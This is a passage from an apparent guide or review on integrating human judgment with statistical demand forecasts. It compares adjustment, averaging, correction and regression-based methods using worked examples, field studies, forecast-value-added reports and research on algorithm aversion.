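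The experts used three methods, in an order that the researchers assigned at random:

- **Judgmental adjustment.** They saw past sales and the system's forecast, then gave a final figure.
- **A 50–50 combination.** They saw past sales but not the system's forecast, and the researchers averaged the two.
- **Divide-and-conquer.** They saw neither. The researchers told them how the system made its forecast and asked whether they wanted to change it, and by how much.

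Divide-and-conquer is the simple form of judgment as a model input.

On average, adjustment reduced the percentage error by 11 points more than the combination and by 15 points more than divide-and-conquer. The advantage came mainly from "correction needed" months, when the outcome fell outside the system's 95% prediction interval. This happened in 23% of cases instead of the expected 5%, so the system was much less reliable than its intervals suggested.

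The researchers also grouped the experts by their trust in the system and by their knowledge, as judged by a contact at their company. The table shows the average reduction in percentage error, in points, when a correction was needed.

| Knowledge and trust in the system | Adjustment | 50–50 combination | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable, low trust | −2 | 11 | 13 |
| Less knowledgeable, high trust | 27 | 6 | 3 |
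| More knowledgeable, low trust | 96 | 15 | 5 |
| More knowledgeable, high trust | 12 | 24 | 7 |

Knowledgeable sceptics did very well when they could adjust the system's forecast. Alvarado-Valencia and colleagues suggest that scepticism kept them from staying too close to a bad forecast. This explanation is plausible and fits the laboratory experiment with noisy data, where people made timid adjustments.

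However, the 96 points seem to come from only about six forecasts. The article doesn't report this number, but its standard errors imply it, since they depend on how many forecasts are in each group. The overall comparison gives every group equal weight, regardless of size. Without the knowledgeable sceptics in months that needed a correction, adjustment's lead over the combination would shrink from 11 points to about 1.

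The median improvement in that group was 34 points, so a single extreme result doesn't explain all of the improvement, and the researchers' checks with other error measures supported the pattern. But six forecasts are a weak basis for telling companies to choose sceptical experts. In the other months, which made up 77% of the data, the methods did not differ significantly.

A firm also can't choose a method by whether the forecast needs correction, because it finds that out only after the month is over. It can look for warning signs, such as a supply restriction or a competitor's move, but it still has to judge whether the information is good enough to act on.

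The researchers expected divide-and-conquer, which hides the system's forecast from the experts, to prevent unnecessary changes and encourage larger ones when they were needed. It did neither to a significant extent. The experts found it hard to judge how much to change a forecast they couldn't see, and many were uneasy about working that way. Under the 50–50 method, more of their explanations were about past sales, which the system had already analysed.

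Some of the experts may have had little private information. They gave no reason for 29% of their forecasts, and about 40% of the reasons they did give concerned historical patterns. The researchers had chosen people who knew the products well, so these proportions could be higher where one planner handles thousands of products.

### Correcting, averaging, or both

The two older statistical methods are more direct alternatives to each other, because both start from a person's independent forecast. Goodwin's *Correct or combine?* compared them using students' forecasts of eight quarterly sales series and real forecasts from two companies. Averaging beat both of the forecasts it combined for the companies, but for the students it did so only in special periods.

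When correction and averaging are used together, the order matters. In the shop example, the planner's forecast for the next promotion is 160, and Theil's correction lowers it to 135. Averaging this with the model's 100 gives 117.5. On the four past promotions, correcting and then averaging would have missed by an average of 12.5 units, compared with 5 for the plain average and 2.5 for the correction alone. Correcting only the planner's forecast removes its upward bias, which had offset the model's downward bias.

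The cash-flow forecasts from the German multinational provide a larger test. The table compares the best version of Theil's correction for each type of series with an equally weighted average of the managers' forecast and a statistical one. ARIMA is a flexible family of statistical models, while damped-trend smoothing projects a trend that gradually flattens. The figures are median changes in mean squared error relative to the managers' own forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

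| Type of series | Best correction | Average with ARIMA | Average with damped-trend smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | −24% | −15% | −22% |
| Trended | −8% | −11% | −16% |
| Seasonal | +3% | −16% | +85% |
| Trended and seasonal | −20% | −30% | −19% |

Correction was slightly better for stable series, and averaging with a suitable model was better for the rest, probably because a good model adds information about trends and seasons that the managers' corrected forecasts may lack. But the choice of model could matter more than the choice of method. For seasonal series, averaging with ARIMA reduced the error by 16%, while averaging with damped-trend smoothing nearly doubled it. As with correction alone, a firm that has to choose in advance would probably gain somewhat less than the best results reported here.

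*The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* tested two ways of combining two forecasts on 68 monthly series, and found that averaging them was far better than having a person merge them unsystematically by judgment. The gains from combining were greatest at short horizons and for series that were easier to forecast.

Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, gives the same advice, but adds that people who do use judgment should start from the statistical forecast and adjust it rather than revise their own. Harvey expects adjustment to work better when the person is an expert with knowledge the model lacks, breaks the problem into parts, and keeps records of past adjustments. It also helps if several people estimate the size of the adjustment.

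### Why the rankings differ

Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement between adjustment and averaging. Suppose an event adds 30 units that the model misses. If the planner predicts an effect of 36, adjustment is 6 units too high, while an equal average of the model's and planner's forecasts adds only 18 and is 12 too low. If the planner predicts 60, adjustment is 30 units too high and averaging is right. In general, as long as the planner gets the direction right, averaging is more accurate only when they overestimate the effect by more than a third.

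But in an ordinary week with no event, if the model is right and the planner makes an unnecessary change of 20 units, averaging halves the error. So the better method depends on how often planners have real news, how much they exaggerate it and how often they make changes without any. Brau and colleagues scored only periods with real news, which favoured adjustment over averaging. Planners at the four companies in the older study by Fildes and colleagues made many unnecessary changes, which a test like this would miss.

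The model's accuracy also matters. In the first laboratory experiment, the screen showed a perfect trend, so people had little reason to adjust for anything except the event. Alvarado-Valencia and colleagues used a system whose forecasts often missed badly, so an expert could add value by noticing when the whole forecast looked wrong. Divide-and-conquer hid the forecast, so experts could not do this. A firm with a better model would have less to lose by hiding its forecasts.

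Noise makes people's estimates less consistent, which increases the value of a learned weight, but it also makes the weight harder to estimate. The noisy experiment gave the regression about ten events in 20 periods, which was enough to learn from despite the noise, whereas the shop has had only four promotions.

Finally, studies can use the same name for different procedures. Armstrong and Collopy ranked using judgment as an input to a model above using it to revise the model's forecast, while both newer studies found the reverse. But Armstrong and Collopy's review included regression and rule-based forecasting, in which data or tested rules help determine how much an input matters. The newer studies simply added a person's estimate to a forecast the person couldn't see. Alvarado-Valencia and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, by Jones and others, in which encouraging divide-and-conquer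 worked better than adjustment.

The evidence against using judgment as an input therefore applies mainly to adding an unchecked estimate in full. When Brau and colleagues used a regression to set the estimate's weight instead, the method went from one of the worst in their experiment to one of the two best.

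## Where the five methods overlap

Most of the methods differ mainly in how they weight the same ingredients, so one equation covers them:

F = a + b × S + c × D

D is again the person's figure minus S, so if the person gives a whole forecast, J, the firm can calculate D as J − S. The constant a moves every forecast up or down by the same amount, and b and c are the weights on the model forecast and the adjustment.

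The table lists the coefficients each method restricts, the resulting equation, and the forecast for the shop's next promotion, where S is 100 and D is +60.

| Method | Restriction | Equation at the shop | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 | S + D | 160 |
| Correction by subtracting the average error | b = 1, c = 1 | −15 + S + D | 145 |
| Theil's correction | b = c | 55 + 0.5 × S + 0.5 × D | 135 |
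| Forecast combination | a = 0, b = 1, c = the person's weight | S + 0.5 × D | 130 |
| Judgment as a model input, added in full | a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 | S + D | 160 |
| Integrative judgment learning | None | 5 + S + 0.5 × D | 135 |
| Human-guided learning | A flag, X, replaces D | S + 25 × X | 125 |

Integrative judgment learning normally estimates all three coefficients, but the shop's S never varied, so b had to be set to 1.

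Choosing a model, writing a rule or describing a promotion in a note doesn't fit the equation, because each changes S itself. A prior belief is closer to the other methods. The new planner who believed promotions add 60 units got a forecast of 132, one fifth of the way from the 125 produced by human-guided learning to the 160 produced by adding the estimate in full.

Because D = J − S, the equation can also be written with the person's whole forecast:

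F = a + (b − c) × S + c × J

For judgmental adjustment, b and c are both 1, so S disappears and F = J. The formula is the same whether a planner adjusts the model's forecast or ignores the model. The model affects the result only because the planner has looked at its forecast.

### Why some of the answers match

Adjustment and judgment as a model input both give 160 because they use the same equation and we assume the planner gives the same figure with or without seeing S.

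Theil's correction and integrative judgment learning both give 135 because S was 100 before every promotion, which makes 55 + 0.5 × S and 5 + S both equal to 105.

The two methods give different forecasts once S changes. Suppose the next promotion is in December, S is 140, and the planner still adds 60. Theil's correction gives 55 + 0.5 × 200 = 155, while integrative judgment learning gives 5 + 140 + 30 = 175. Theil's forecast is lower because it halves the allowance for December as well as the planner's estimate of the promotion. A record covering more seasons would probably change the slope, but the same slope would still apply to both.

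The equal average gives the planner's adjustment the same weight, 0.5, but has no constant. Its forecasts for the four past promotions were 5 units too low on average, and adding that to its forecast of 130 gives 135.

Two calculations in earlier sections each gave about 137. The first estimated the best weights for an average, and the second fitted integrative judgment learning with 48 quiet weeks included. The quiet weeks pushed the constant almost to zero, so the second regression was nearly the same as the first.

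Human-guided learning's forecast of 125 can be seen as a correction of the model's forecast instead of the planner's. The model's forecasts were 25 units too low on average in promotion weeks, so the method adds 25. The planner's were 15 too high, so the simplest correction of J subtracts 15.

### One regression with several names

In 1984, Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan proposed using regression to combine forecasts. The usual practice was to make the weights add to 1 and leave out the constant, which in the shop's notation means b = 1 and a = 0. They recommended adding a constant and leaving the weights free. This lets the regression remove bias, and it worked better than the usual practice on their data, a set of hog price forecasts. But it did badly on the four US macroeconomic series described earlier.

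If one forecast comes from a person and the other from a model, this regression gives the same forecasts as integrative judgment learning. The newer method uses S and D instead of S and J, but ordinary least squares produces the same forecasts from either pair. At the shop, 5 + S + 0.5 × D is the same as 5 + 0.5 × S + 0.5 × J, which is 5 units more than the average of S and J.

If a firm adds S to Theil's regression, quantitative correction becomes the same calculation as combination with estimated weights.

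The choice between D and J does matter when the weights are estimated with a method that shrinks coefficients, as is often done when data are scarce. Shrinking the weight on D towards zero brings the forecast closer to the model's, but shrinking the weight on J does this only if the weight on S rises to compensate.

### Cases that fit two categories

**Averaging S with a forecast that someone has already adjusted** only halves the adjustment, although it looks like combination. Brau and colleagues define combination as an average of independent forecasts, but the work by Franses and Legerstee that they cite in its favour studied experts who had seen the model's forecast. Blattberg and Hoch's study is a better test of combination because, as Fildes and colleagues point out, the companies in it combined forecasts instead of adjusting them.

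**Correcting a forecast after someone has adjusted it** belongs partly to adjustment and partly to correction. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) recommends monitoring adjustments and estimating their persistent errors so that the firm can correct the final forecast. If the firm applies Theil's regression to the adjusted forecast, S and D must share a weight. This is a problem when the planner is biased and the model is not, because the correction shrinks the good part of the forecast along with the bad. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem at the four companies by using a regression that gave S and D separate weights, years before Brau and colleagues named integrative judgment learning.

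**An event flag** is an ordinary indicator variable, like those statisticians use for holidays and strikes. If the shop loaded its promotion calendar into the model, the software would mark the same four weeks and estimate the same effect of 25 units. Choosing that variable would count as judgment as a model input, which Brau and colleagues define to include selecting variables. Human-guided learning differs because a person decides each week whether to set the flag to 1, possibly using news that no calendar contains. It therefore makes most sense for events that a firm cannot record automatically. For planned promotions, using the calendar takes less work and avoids the risk that someone forgets to set the flag.

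**An adjustment that only repeats the last error** hardly needs a person to make it. Armstrong and Collopy describe a mechanical rule that adds half of the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model was 20 units too low last month, the rule adds 10 this month, so a = 10 and c = 0. After reviewing adjustments to econometric forecasts, they concluded that this rule could produce gains comparable to those from experts' revisions, though they also cite a later study by McNees in which the experts did better. Even so, an adjustment can be accurate without containing any private information.

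### Where earlier reviews drew the lines

Webby and O'Connor (1996), in *Judgemental and statistical time series forecasting*, examined four methods of integrating what people know with a statistical forecast. They considered adjustment viable but thought simple combination might be better. They also saw promise in decomposition, breaking a forecast into parts and judging each separately. Decomposition puts no restriction on a, b or c. It is a way for the person to arrive at J or D, and could be used with any of the methods.

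Two years later, Armstrong and Collopy listed five procedures: revising a judgmental forecast, combining forecasts, revising a statistical forecast, rule-based forecasting and econometric forecasting. In both kinds of revision, the person's final number is the forecast, so the formula is F = J. They differ only in whether the person starts with their own forecast or the model's. It is a coincidence that this list and the 2023 classification both have five categories, since the list leaves out statistical correction and two of its procedures would come under judgment as a model input in the 2023 classification.

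*Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts* (Goodwin, 2002) uses a simpler division, between voluntary and mechanical integration. In voluntary integration, the person decides how much to use the model's forecast, while in mechanical integration a formula does. Integrative judgment learning can involve both. In the retailer's field study, planners first decided how far to move from S, and a regression then changed the weight on their decision.

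In 2004, Ritzman and Sanders looked at how companies could pool the marketing department's judgment with the operations department's data. Their four methods, which are the first four on Brau and colleagues' list, were adjustment, correction, combination and judgment as an input to model building. They considered the last an objective and unbiased way to integrate judgment and data.

In their review, Arvan and colleagues defined their subject as methods that integrate an expert's judgment into quantitative models. Taken literally, this definition fits model inputs and learned weights better than hand adjustment, where the expert receives the model's forecast and sets the final forecast. Siemsen co-wrote both that review and the 2023 article, so their two lists are not independent.

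Blanc identified four approaches in the earlier surveys, one of which, judgmental bootstrapping, is missing from the 2023 list. In this method, which is unrelated to the resampling technique also called bootstrapping, a statistical model learns to predict J from the information the person had. The firm then uses this prediction instead of asking the person. The prediction removes the person's random inconsistency but keeps their biases, and it can't include news that only the person knows. Blanc reports that early studies found considerable evidence for the method, but later researchers attributed this to unrealistic assumptions, such as that contextual information doesn't matter. Judgmental bootstrapping combines data with a person's past habits, so it is reasonable to leave it off a list about current human judgment.

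### Does the fifth category deserve its own place?

The fifth category, integrative judgment learning, appears to be Brau and colleagues' own addition. The reprint of their article in *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* lists it among five established categories, but later contrasts it with "the existing integration methods", as if it were new. The reprint also mentions earlier research that, like the magazine study, used judgmental forecasts as predictive variables.

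The method's definition is looser than its equation. It is defined as using judgment from previous periods as a predictive variable, which could mean putting last month's adjustment into this month's forecast. In the equation, the predictor is the current adjustment, and previous adjustments only help to estimate its weight. Someone working from the definition alone could therefore build the wrong system.

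Granger and Ramanathan's regression already covers the method mathematically, but the firm collects and uses the judgment differently. The planner can give an adjustment, may have seen S, and gets a new weight every period. A separate name for the method helps managers avoid two mistakes. A manager who thought of it as combination might hide S from the planner unnecessarily, and one who thought of it as Theil's correction might leave S out of the regression.

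However, treating integrative judgment learning as a separate category can mislead readers who are weighing the evidence. A search limited to that name would find very few studies and miss decades of research on estimated weights, including findings that equal weights often do better when records are short. There is even less reason to count human-guided learning as a sixth category, because it is a regression with an indicator variable, and only the planner's task is new.

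### The same formula with different questions

The equation treats J and D as interchangeable, which is right once the firm has both numbers. But the planner has to produce one of them first, and that number can depend on the question and on what the planner has just seen. According to *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, people are not perfectly consistent, and if they were, it would make no difference whether the firm asked for J or D.

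The laboratory experiment is good evidence of this. Adjustment was more accurate than judgment as a model input, even though both used the same formula and the same S. The gap must come from what people entered, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was caused by seeing S, the wording of the question or something else, such as the model-input group being unable to enter negative numbers.

People can also make opposite mistakes depending on which forecast comes first. Those who see the statistical forecast first often stay too close to it. But in an experiment by Lim and O'Connor that Armstrong and Collopy describe, people who made their own forecast before seeing the statistical one put too much weight on their own.

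In the earlier example, the planner who sees S first makes every adjustment half as large, so the next one is +30. The table shows how this would change the forecasts for the methods in which the planner might see S.

| Method | Planner doesn't stay close to S | Planner moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | 160 | 130 |
| Correction by subtracting the average error | 145 | 135 |
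| Theil's correction | 135 | 135 |
| Averaging with S | 130 | 115 |
| Integrative judgment learning | 135 | 135 |
| Human-guided learning | 125 | 125 |

Integrative judgment learning gives the same forecast because the regression doubles c to make up for the smaller adjustments. Theil's correction also compensates here, but only because S is constant. Human-guided learning is unaffected because it doesn't use the size of the adjustment. A fixed rule doesn't compensate for the smaller adjustments, so its forecast changes.

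### When people average in their heads

A manager who mentally averages their own forecast with S is still adjusting by hand, because they chose the weight and can change it at any time.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested this in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As the researchers had hypothesized, participants gave the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, and this "naïve advice-weighting" increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

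A small example shows why the constant weight causes such large errors. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units for each of two products, which would be correct without special news. The planner has no extra information about the first product but misreads its chart and expects sales of 120. For the second, the planner reads the chart correctly and knows of an extra order for 40 units, so the right forecast is 140. If the planner mentally averages these forecasts with the model's, the results are 110 and 120. The first is 10 units too high because of the misreading, and the second is 20 too low because it includes only half of the extra order.

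Learning one weight for both adjustments can't fix this. With a = 0 and b = 1, the regression through these two cases sets c to 1.6, which gives forecasts of 116 and 132. This improves the second forecast but worsens the first, because the regression amplifies the chart-reading error along with the news. Correcting adjustments afterwards is easy when they are consistently too small, but not when they mix news with noise.

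The experiments also tested remedies. Telling users which information the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm remained a black box. A third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop people from averaging and have them depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%. In effect, the intervention directed people to think about D instead of J while still letting them see S. That is encouraging for firms whose planners dislike working without the model's forecast, though predicting demand for 20 products online is much simpler than doing it every week for thousands.

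Goodwin's earlier paper, *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), similarly found that people make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts but also ignore forecasts that would be an ideal baseline when adjusting for a special event. Telling people to trust the model more, or less, would therefore solve one problem and worsen the other.

Research in other fields suggests that the weights people give to different sources are often wrong on average too. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists who received predictions from an AI system. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't allow for the correlation between the two, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same shadow on a scan,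 their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. But people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still give it less weight than it deserves relative to their own opinion. The paper also found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Results from students and online workers may therefore understate how much professional planners resist a model.

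Armstrong and Collopy cite some field evidence for using formal procedures to weight forecasts. In a study of revenue forecasting by US state governments, states with formal procedures for combining forecasts were more accurate than those that weighted them subjectively. However, the states chose their own procedures, and those with formal ones may also have had better forecasters.

A formula also has to match how the firm collects its judgments. If the shop estimates c as 0.5 while S is hidden, then starts showing S and the planner moves only half as far, integrative judgment learning will at first forecast 5 + 100 + 15 = 120 instead of 135. If the shop learns its weights with S visible and then hides S, the forecast will be 5 + 100 + 60 = 165. In both cases the equation and the planner's knowledge stay the same, but the old coefficients no longer fit the planner's answers.

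## Choosing a method and checking that it helps

The right method depends on what the planner knows, how often similar events happen and who will use the forecast. A firm can work through five questions in order:

1. **Does the person know anything that the model does not?** If not, use the model alone. Changes without new information mostly add noise, and they take time.
2. **Do the events recur, and does anyone label them?** If a promotion is in the marketing calendar, add the calendar to the model. If events recur but only the planner hears about them, use human-guided learning or integrative judgment learning, because a regression can learn from earlier cases. If nothing similar has happened before, adjust by hand or take an average.
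3. **Is the record long enough to estimate a bias or a weight?** Count events, not weeks. With fewer than about ten, a fixed rule is usually safer, such as half the adjustment or the average effect of past events. With 20 or 30, a firm can usually estimate one weight, and with hundreds it can estimate one for each kind of event.
4. **Can the firm get an independent forecast?** If the planner can forecast before seeing S, averaging is a good default, and Theil's correction becomes an option as the record grows. If the planner has already seen S, put a weight on D instead.
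5. **Who has to accept the result?** A planner who answers for the forecast may ignore a formula that leaves them no say, so some room for adjustment can be worth its cost. If several departments pay for mistakes, they need to agree on the number.

The cut-offs in question 3 are rough. Estimating a weight requires a longer record to be useful when the person and the model are about equally accurate, as the earlier averaging examples showed.

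### Does the planner really know something?

Planners tend to believe that they know something useful, so a firm should check this belief against its records. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele derive a test in the web appendix to their field experiment at the spare-parts chain, where overrides raised profits. The firm regresses the model's past misses, A − S, on the planner's adjustments, D. If the slope is above 0.5, using the adjustments in full makes the errors less variable. If it is below 0.5, full adjustments make them more variable, even if the planner has some useful private information.

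This is because an adjustment adds its own variance to the error variance and subtracts twice its covariance with the model's error. At the spare-parts chain, the variance was 2,361 and the covariance 2,065, so the slope was 0.87. Using the adjustments in full reduced the error variance by 1,768, which is 98% of the most that any single weight could have achieved, so a learned weight would have added almost nothing. By contrast, the estimated weights on upward adjustments in the four-company study were all below 0.5.

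A high slope doesn't prove that the planner has private information. Kesavan and colleagues point out that managers may only be correcting a bias in the model, which a formula could do instead.

### A retailer with thousands of promotions

Suppose a chain runs 3,000 promotions a year. Most are in the marketing calendar, so the firm should first add their dates, discounts and displays to the model. The planners' private information is then limited to what the calendar lacks, such as a late delivery or a competitor's closing sale. These events recur, so planners can pick a reason from a short list and enter the size of the adjustment. The firm can later test whether using these sizes makes forecasts more accurate than simply flagging that an event occurred.

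The firm runs so many promotions that it has plenty of data if it pools similar products and stores. If the effects of individual promotions have a standard deviation of 10 units, the standard error of the average is 5 with four promotions but only 0.5 with 400. Measuring effects as percentages of normal sales would keep the largest stores from dominating the estimate.

Flags may well be enough. In the promotion experiments from *Use and misuse of information*, forecasters could see the average effect of past promotions but still forecast too small an effect.

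Asking for an independent forecast of every product would be unrealistic. Fildes and Goodwin report that forecasters at the retailer in the four-company study adjusted only about 8% of their forecasts. Each forecaster still made roughly 520 adjustments a week, which would leave less than five minutes per adjustment even if they did nothing else in a 40-hour week.

The spare-parts chain should therefore decide which products deserve a planner's time. The 10% of products that had earned the highest gross margin in the previous year produced 66% of the profit gain from overrides. The top 30% produced 107%, because overrides reduced profits on some of the less valuable products. The chain could apparently have left the other 70% to the algorithm and made slightly more money.

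### A one-off strategic forecast

A company deciding how large a data centre to build has almost the opposite problem. Olavson, in *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, describes how Google makes such decisions years in advance because land, power and construction take so long. Google has one global series to forecast, with too little history to estimate a reliable weight for anyone's judgment. Empty space costs much less than a shortage, so Google plans for more demand than the most likely level.

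Suppose a firm's model forecasts a need for 100 megawatts of capacity in four years, while its product teams independently forecast 160. If nobody can explain the difference, the average, 130, is a sensible default. But with so much money at stake, the firm has good reason to look for an explanation first. If a signed contract accounts for 40 of the extra 60 megawatts, the firm could count those 40 in full and half of the unexplained 20, for a forecast of 150. It can then add a separate margin for unexpectedly high demand.

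Google requires internal customers, the finance department and operations teams to approve the final forecast. If the customers' forecast differs greatly from the statistical one, the gap needs an explanation that everyone understands. This process takes a lot of time, which is reasonable for one expensive decision but not for thousands of routine ones.

Olavson gives results for a related task, forecasting the need for new servers and their parts:

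| Approach | Safety stock of parts | Excess stock from forecast bias |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' forecasts | 1× | About 30% of the forecast |
| Statistical forecasts alone (never introduced) | 3× | None, in theory |
| Both, followed by agreement | 0.6× | None |

The statistical forecasts had very wide ranges because past product launches had caused sudden jumps in demand. Customers often knew when the next launch was coming, so using their forecasts let Google hold much less stock. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison at one company, which also improved its statistical model and made teams more accountable for their forecasts.

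### What to log

Whichever method it chooses, the firm should record five things for every forecast:

- **S**, saved before anyone changes it, with the date and the version of the model.
- **D**, including zeros. The log should distinguish a forecast that someone reviewed and left alone from one that nobody looked at.
- **The reason**, chosen from a short list, with space for a note.
- **The final forecast**, after any formula has changed the planner's figure.
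- **The outcome**, with a mark if the product sold out.

If the planner makes an independent forecast, the log should include J too. Logging one main reason is probably enough. The retailer in *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* also let planners give a secondary reason, but told the researchers to ignore the secondary reasons because they were often vague.

Planners should enter their changes in the forecasting system. The researcher Anna Sroginis notes that planners typically make changes elsewhere because many systems offer little support for judgment, which makes the changes hard to track and evaluate. A log of the changes is also more reliable than memory. The *Human judgment* chapter describes hindsight bias, in which people later believe that their forecasts were more accurate than they were.

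### A fair test

The log allows the firm to test a method before relying on it:

1. Fit any weights or corrections to the earlier part of the record.
2. Forecast the later part, using only information that the firm had when it made each original forecast.
3. Compare the results with three benchmarks on the same products and weeks.
4. Report event weeks and ordinary weeks separately, and then together.

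The first benchmark is S, the model's forecast without any adjustment. The second is a + b × S, which recalibrates S without using judgment. The 2023 field study did not include this comparison. The third is S plus half the adjustment. This requires no estimation, so a learned weight should beat it to justify the extra work.

The shop can try this on its third and fourth promotions, forecasting each one from only the promotions before it. The model's forecast, S, was the same for every promotion, so recalibrating it means adding the model's average past error (actual minus forecast).

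| Forecast | Error, promotion 3 | Error, promotion 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S untouched | 20 | 35 | 27.5 |
| S plus the full adjustment | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| S recalibrated | 2.5 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Integrative judgment learning | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| S plus half the adjustment | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Integrative judgment learning reduces the model's average error by 22.5 units. Most of that gain is possible without using the size of the planner's adjustments, since recalibration ignores it and still reduces the error by 19.6 units. The half-adjustment rule does better still. These results come from only two promotions, and a larger test might well reverse the order of these methods.

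Testing only promotion weeks hides the value of the planner's flags. Someone had to identify those weeks, so the recalibrated forecast here is the same as human-guided learning. A comparison over all weeks would show that value, because recalibration would be done without information about upcoming promotions.

Past records also can't show how planners will behave once they know about the new method. If the method passes the first test, the firm should try it live on a random selection of products, keep the old process for the rest, and compare the two groups.

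### Forecast value added as a routine

A firm can repeat much of this comparison every month or quarter by calculating forecast value added. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, recommends comparing each step in the process with the one before it, starting from a naive forecast that repeats the last value. A year of weekly forecasts for 100 products gives 5,200 rows of data, which the firm can summarise in a "stairstep" report. Gilliland's example is:

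| Step | MAPE | Value added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | – |
| Statistical forecast | 40% | +10 points |
| Final forecast after overrides | 42% | −2 points |

Here the statistical model is useful, but the managers' changes have made its forecasts slightly worse. The firm should first check that the two-point difference is not due to chance, and then find out which changes made the forecasts worse. Averages can also hide large differences between products. At the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the statistical forecasts were five points better than the naive ones on average, but considerably worse for many products.

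A naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is a fair benchmark but can be a bad basis for planning. If a product sells 1,000 units one week and 100 the next, a factory that followed the naive forecast would speed up and then slow down. Gilliland suggests falling back on a steadier method, such as a moving average, when the existing process adds no value.

The report can also change how people behave. Salespeople at the mattress company Tempur-Pedic had to adjust every statistical forecast until Eric Wilson, who ran the process, challenged them instead to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. They then made fewer frivolous adjustments.

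### Luck, accuracy and money

Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, accepts the measure as a one-off check but argues against using it continuously. Doherty works for Lokad, a supply chain optimisation company that promotes a different approach, but the objections deserve an answer.

An override can improve a forecast by luck. A planner may raise a forecast because of a new slogan, and sales may rise because of the weather. Doherty argues that collecting more data doesn't help, because forecast value added still can't confirm the planner's reason. This is right about any single override but too strong in general, because many overrides together can provide evidence against luck. A small change in a random direction improves a forecast about half the time. If 60 of a planner's 100 overrides help, the probability of doing at least that well by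 luck is about 3%. This calculation assumes that the overrides are independent, so 100 changes for the same heatwave should count as little more than one.

A stronger objection is that forecast value added doesn't measure what errors cost. Suppose customers want 100 units of a product, and a shop loses $20 for each unit it is short and $2 for each unit left over. Stocking the model's forecast of 90 costs the shop $200, while stocking the planner's less accurate forecast of 115 costs $30. The shop could avoid this problem by setting its safety stock separately, but forecast value added would still treat an error on a cheap product the same as an equal percentage error on an expensive one.

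Field experiments confirm that accuracy and profit can diverge. At the spare-parts chain, overrides improved accuracy about equally for products from large and small suppliers, but they raised profits significantly more for products from large suppliers.

The effect of human judgment may also depend on what merchants can change. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool's decisions, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. In the later spare-parts experiment, they could change only the forecasts that went into the algorithm, and profits rose. Firms may therefore do better to let people change forecasts but not decisions, though no single experiment compared the two arrangements.

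In both experiments, merchants improved forecasts for products whose sales were still growing. In the later one, overrides reduced the mean squared error by 61% for 521 growth products and by almost nothing for the other 16,955. In the consumer goods experiment by Revilla and colleagues, however, full human involvement roughly doubled the error for new products. A firm should therefore test the methods on its own new products before adopting a rule for them.

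The benefit also has to exceed the cost of the planners' time. Fildes and Goodwin describe a pharmaceutical company that held 17 forecast review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time. At $100 an hour, those meetings would have to save $8,000 a month to break even.

### Algorithm aversion and keeping some control

A more accurate method helps little if planners refuse to follow it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's forecasts even when they are better than one's own. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied a simple remedy, letting people change the forecasts a little.

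*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three studies in which people who were paid for accuracy chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes, which suggested to them that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot.

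A firm could therefore let planners change the model's forecast, S, by up to 5% without giving a reason, and require evidence for anything larger. Small changes are the least likely to improve a forecast, so the main purpose of the 5% allowance is to get people to accept the model. The allowance can do little harm, because changing a forecast of 100 units by 5 adds at most 5 units of error.

Aversion to algorithms may persist partly because people don't notice when the algorithm is better. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, found that users were more likely to notice superior performance by a human than by an algorithm. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, describe earlier research in which people preferred algorithmic forecasts until they saw the outcomes, and then preferred human ones.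 In one of their own experiments, guidance showing how accurate both kinds of forecast were could eliminate the effect of seeing the outcomes. The stairstep report provides similar guidance.

Feedback can also help people learn when to trust a model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI systems, only ten of which told participants the correct answers as they went along. It compared each human–AI team with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When the AI's output came with an explanation, teams scored 0.30 standard deviations above that benchmark with feedback and 0.31 below it without feedback.

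This evidence supports feedback only tentatively, because none of the studies randomly varied it and the interval around the 0.30 ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Planners may also learn more slowly than laboratory participants, because they often wait weeks for an outcome. Even so, telling planners how their adjustments turned out takes little effort, and explaining the model without this feedback may achieve little.

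### Effort and incentives

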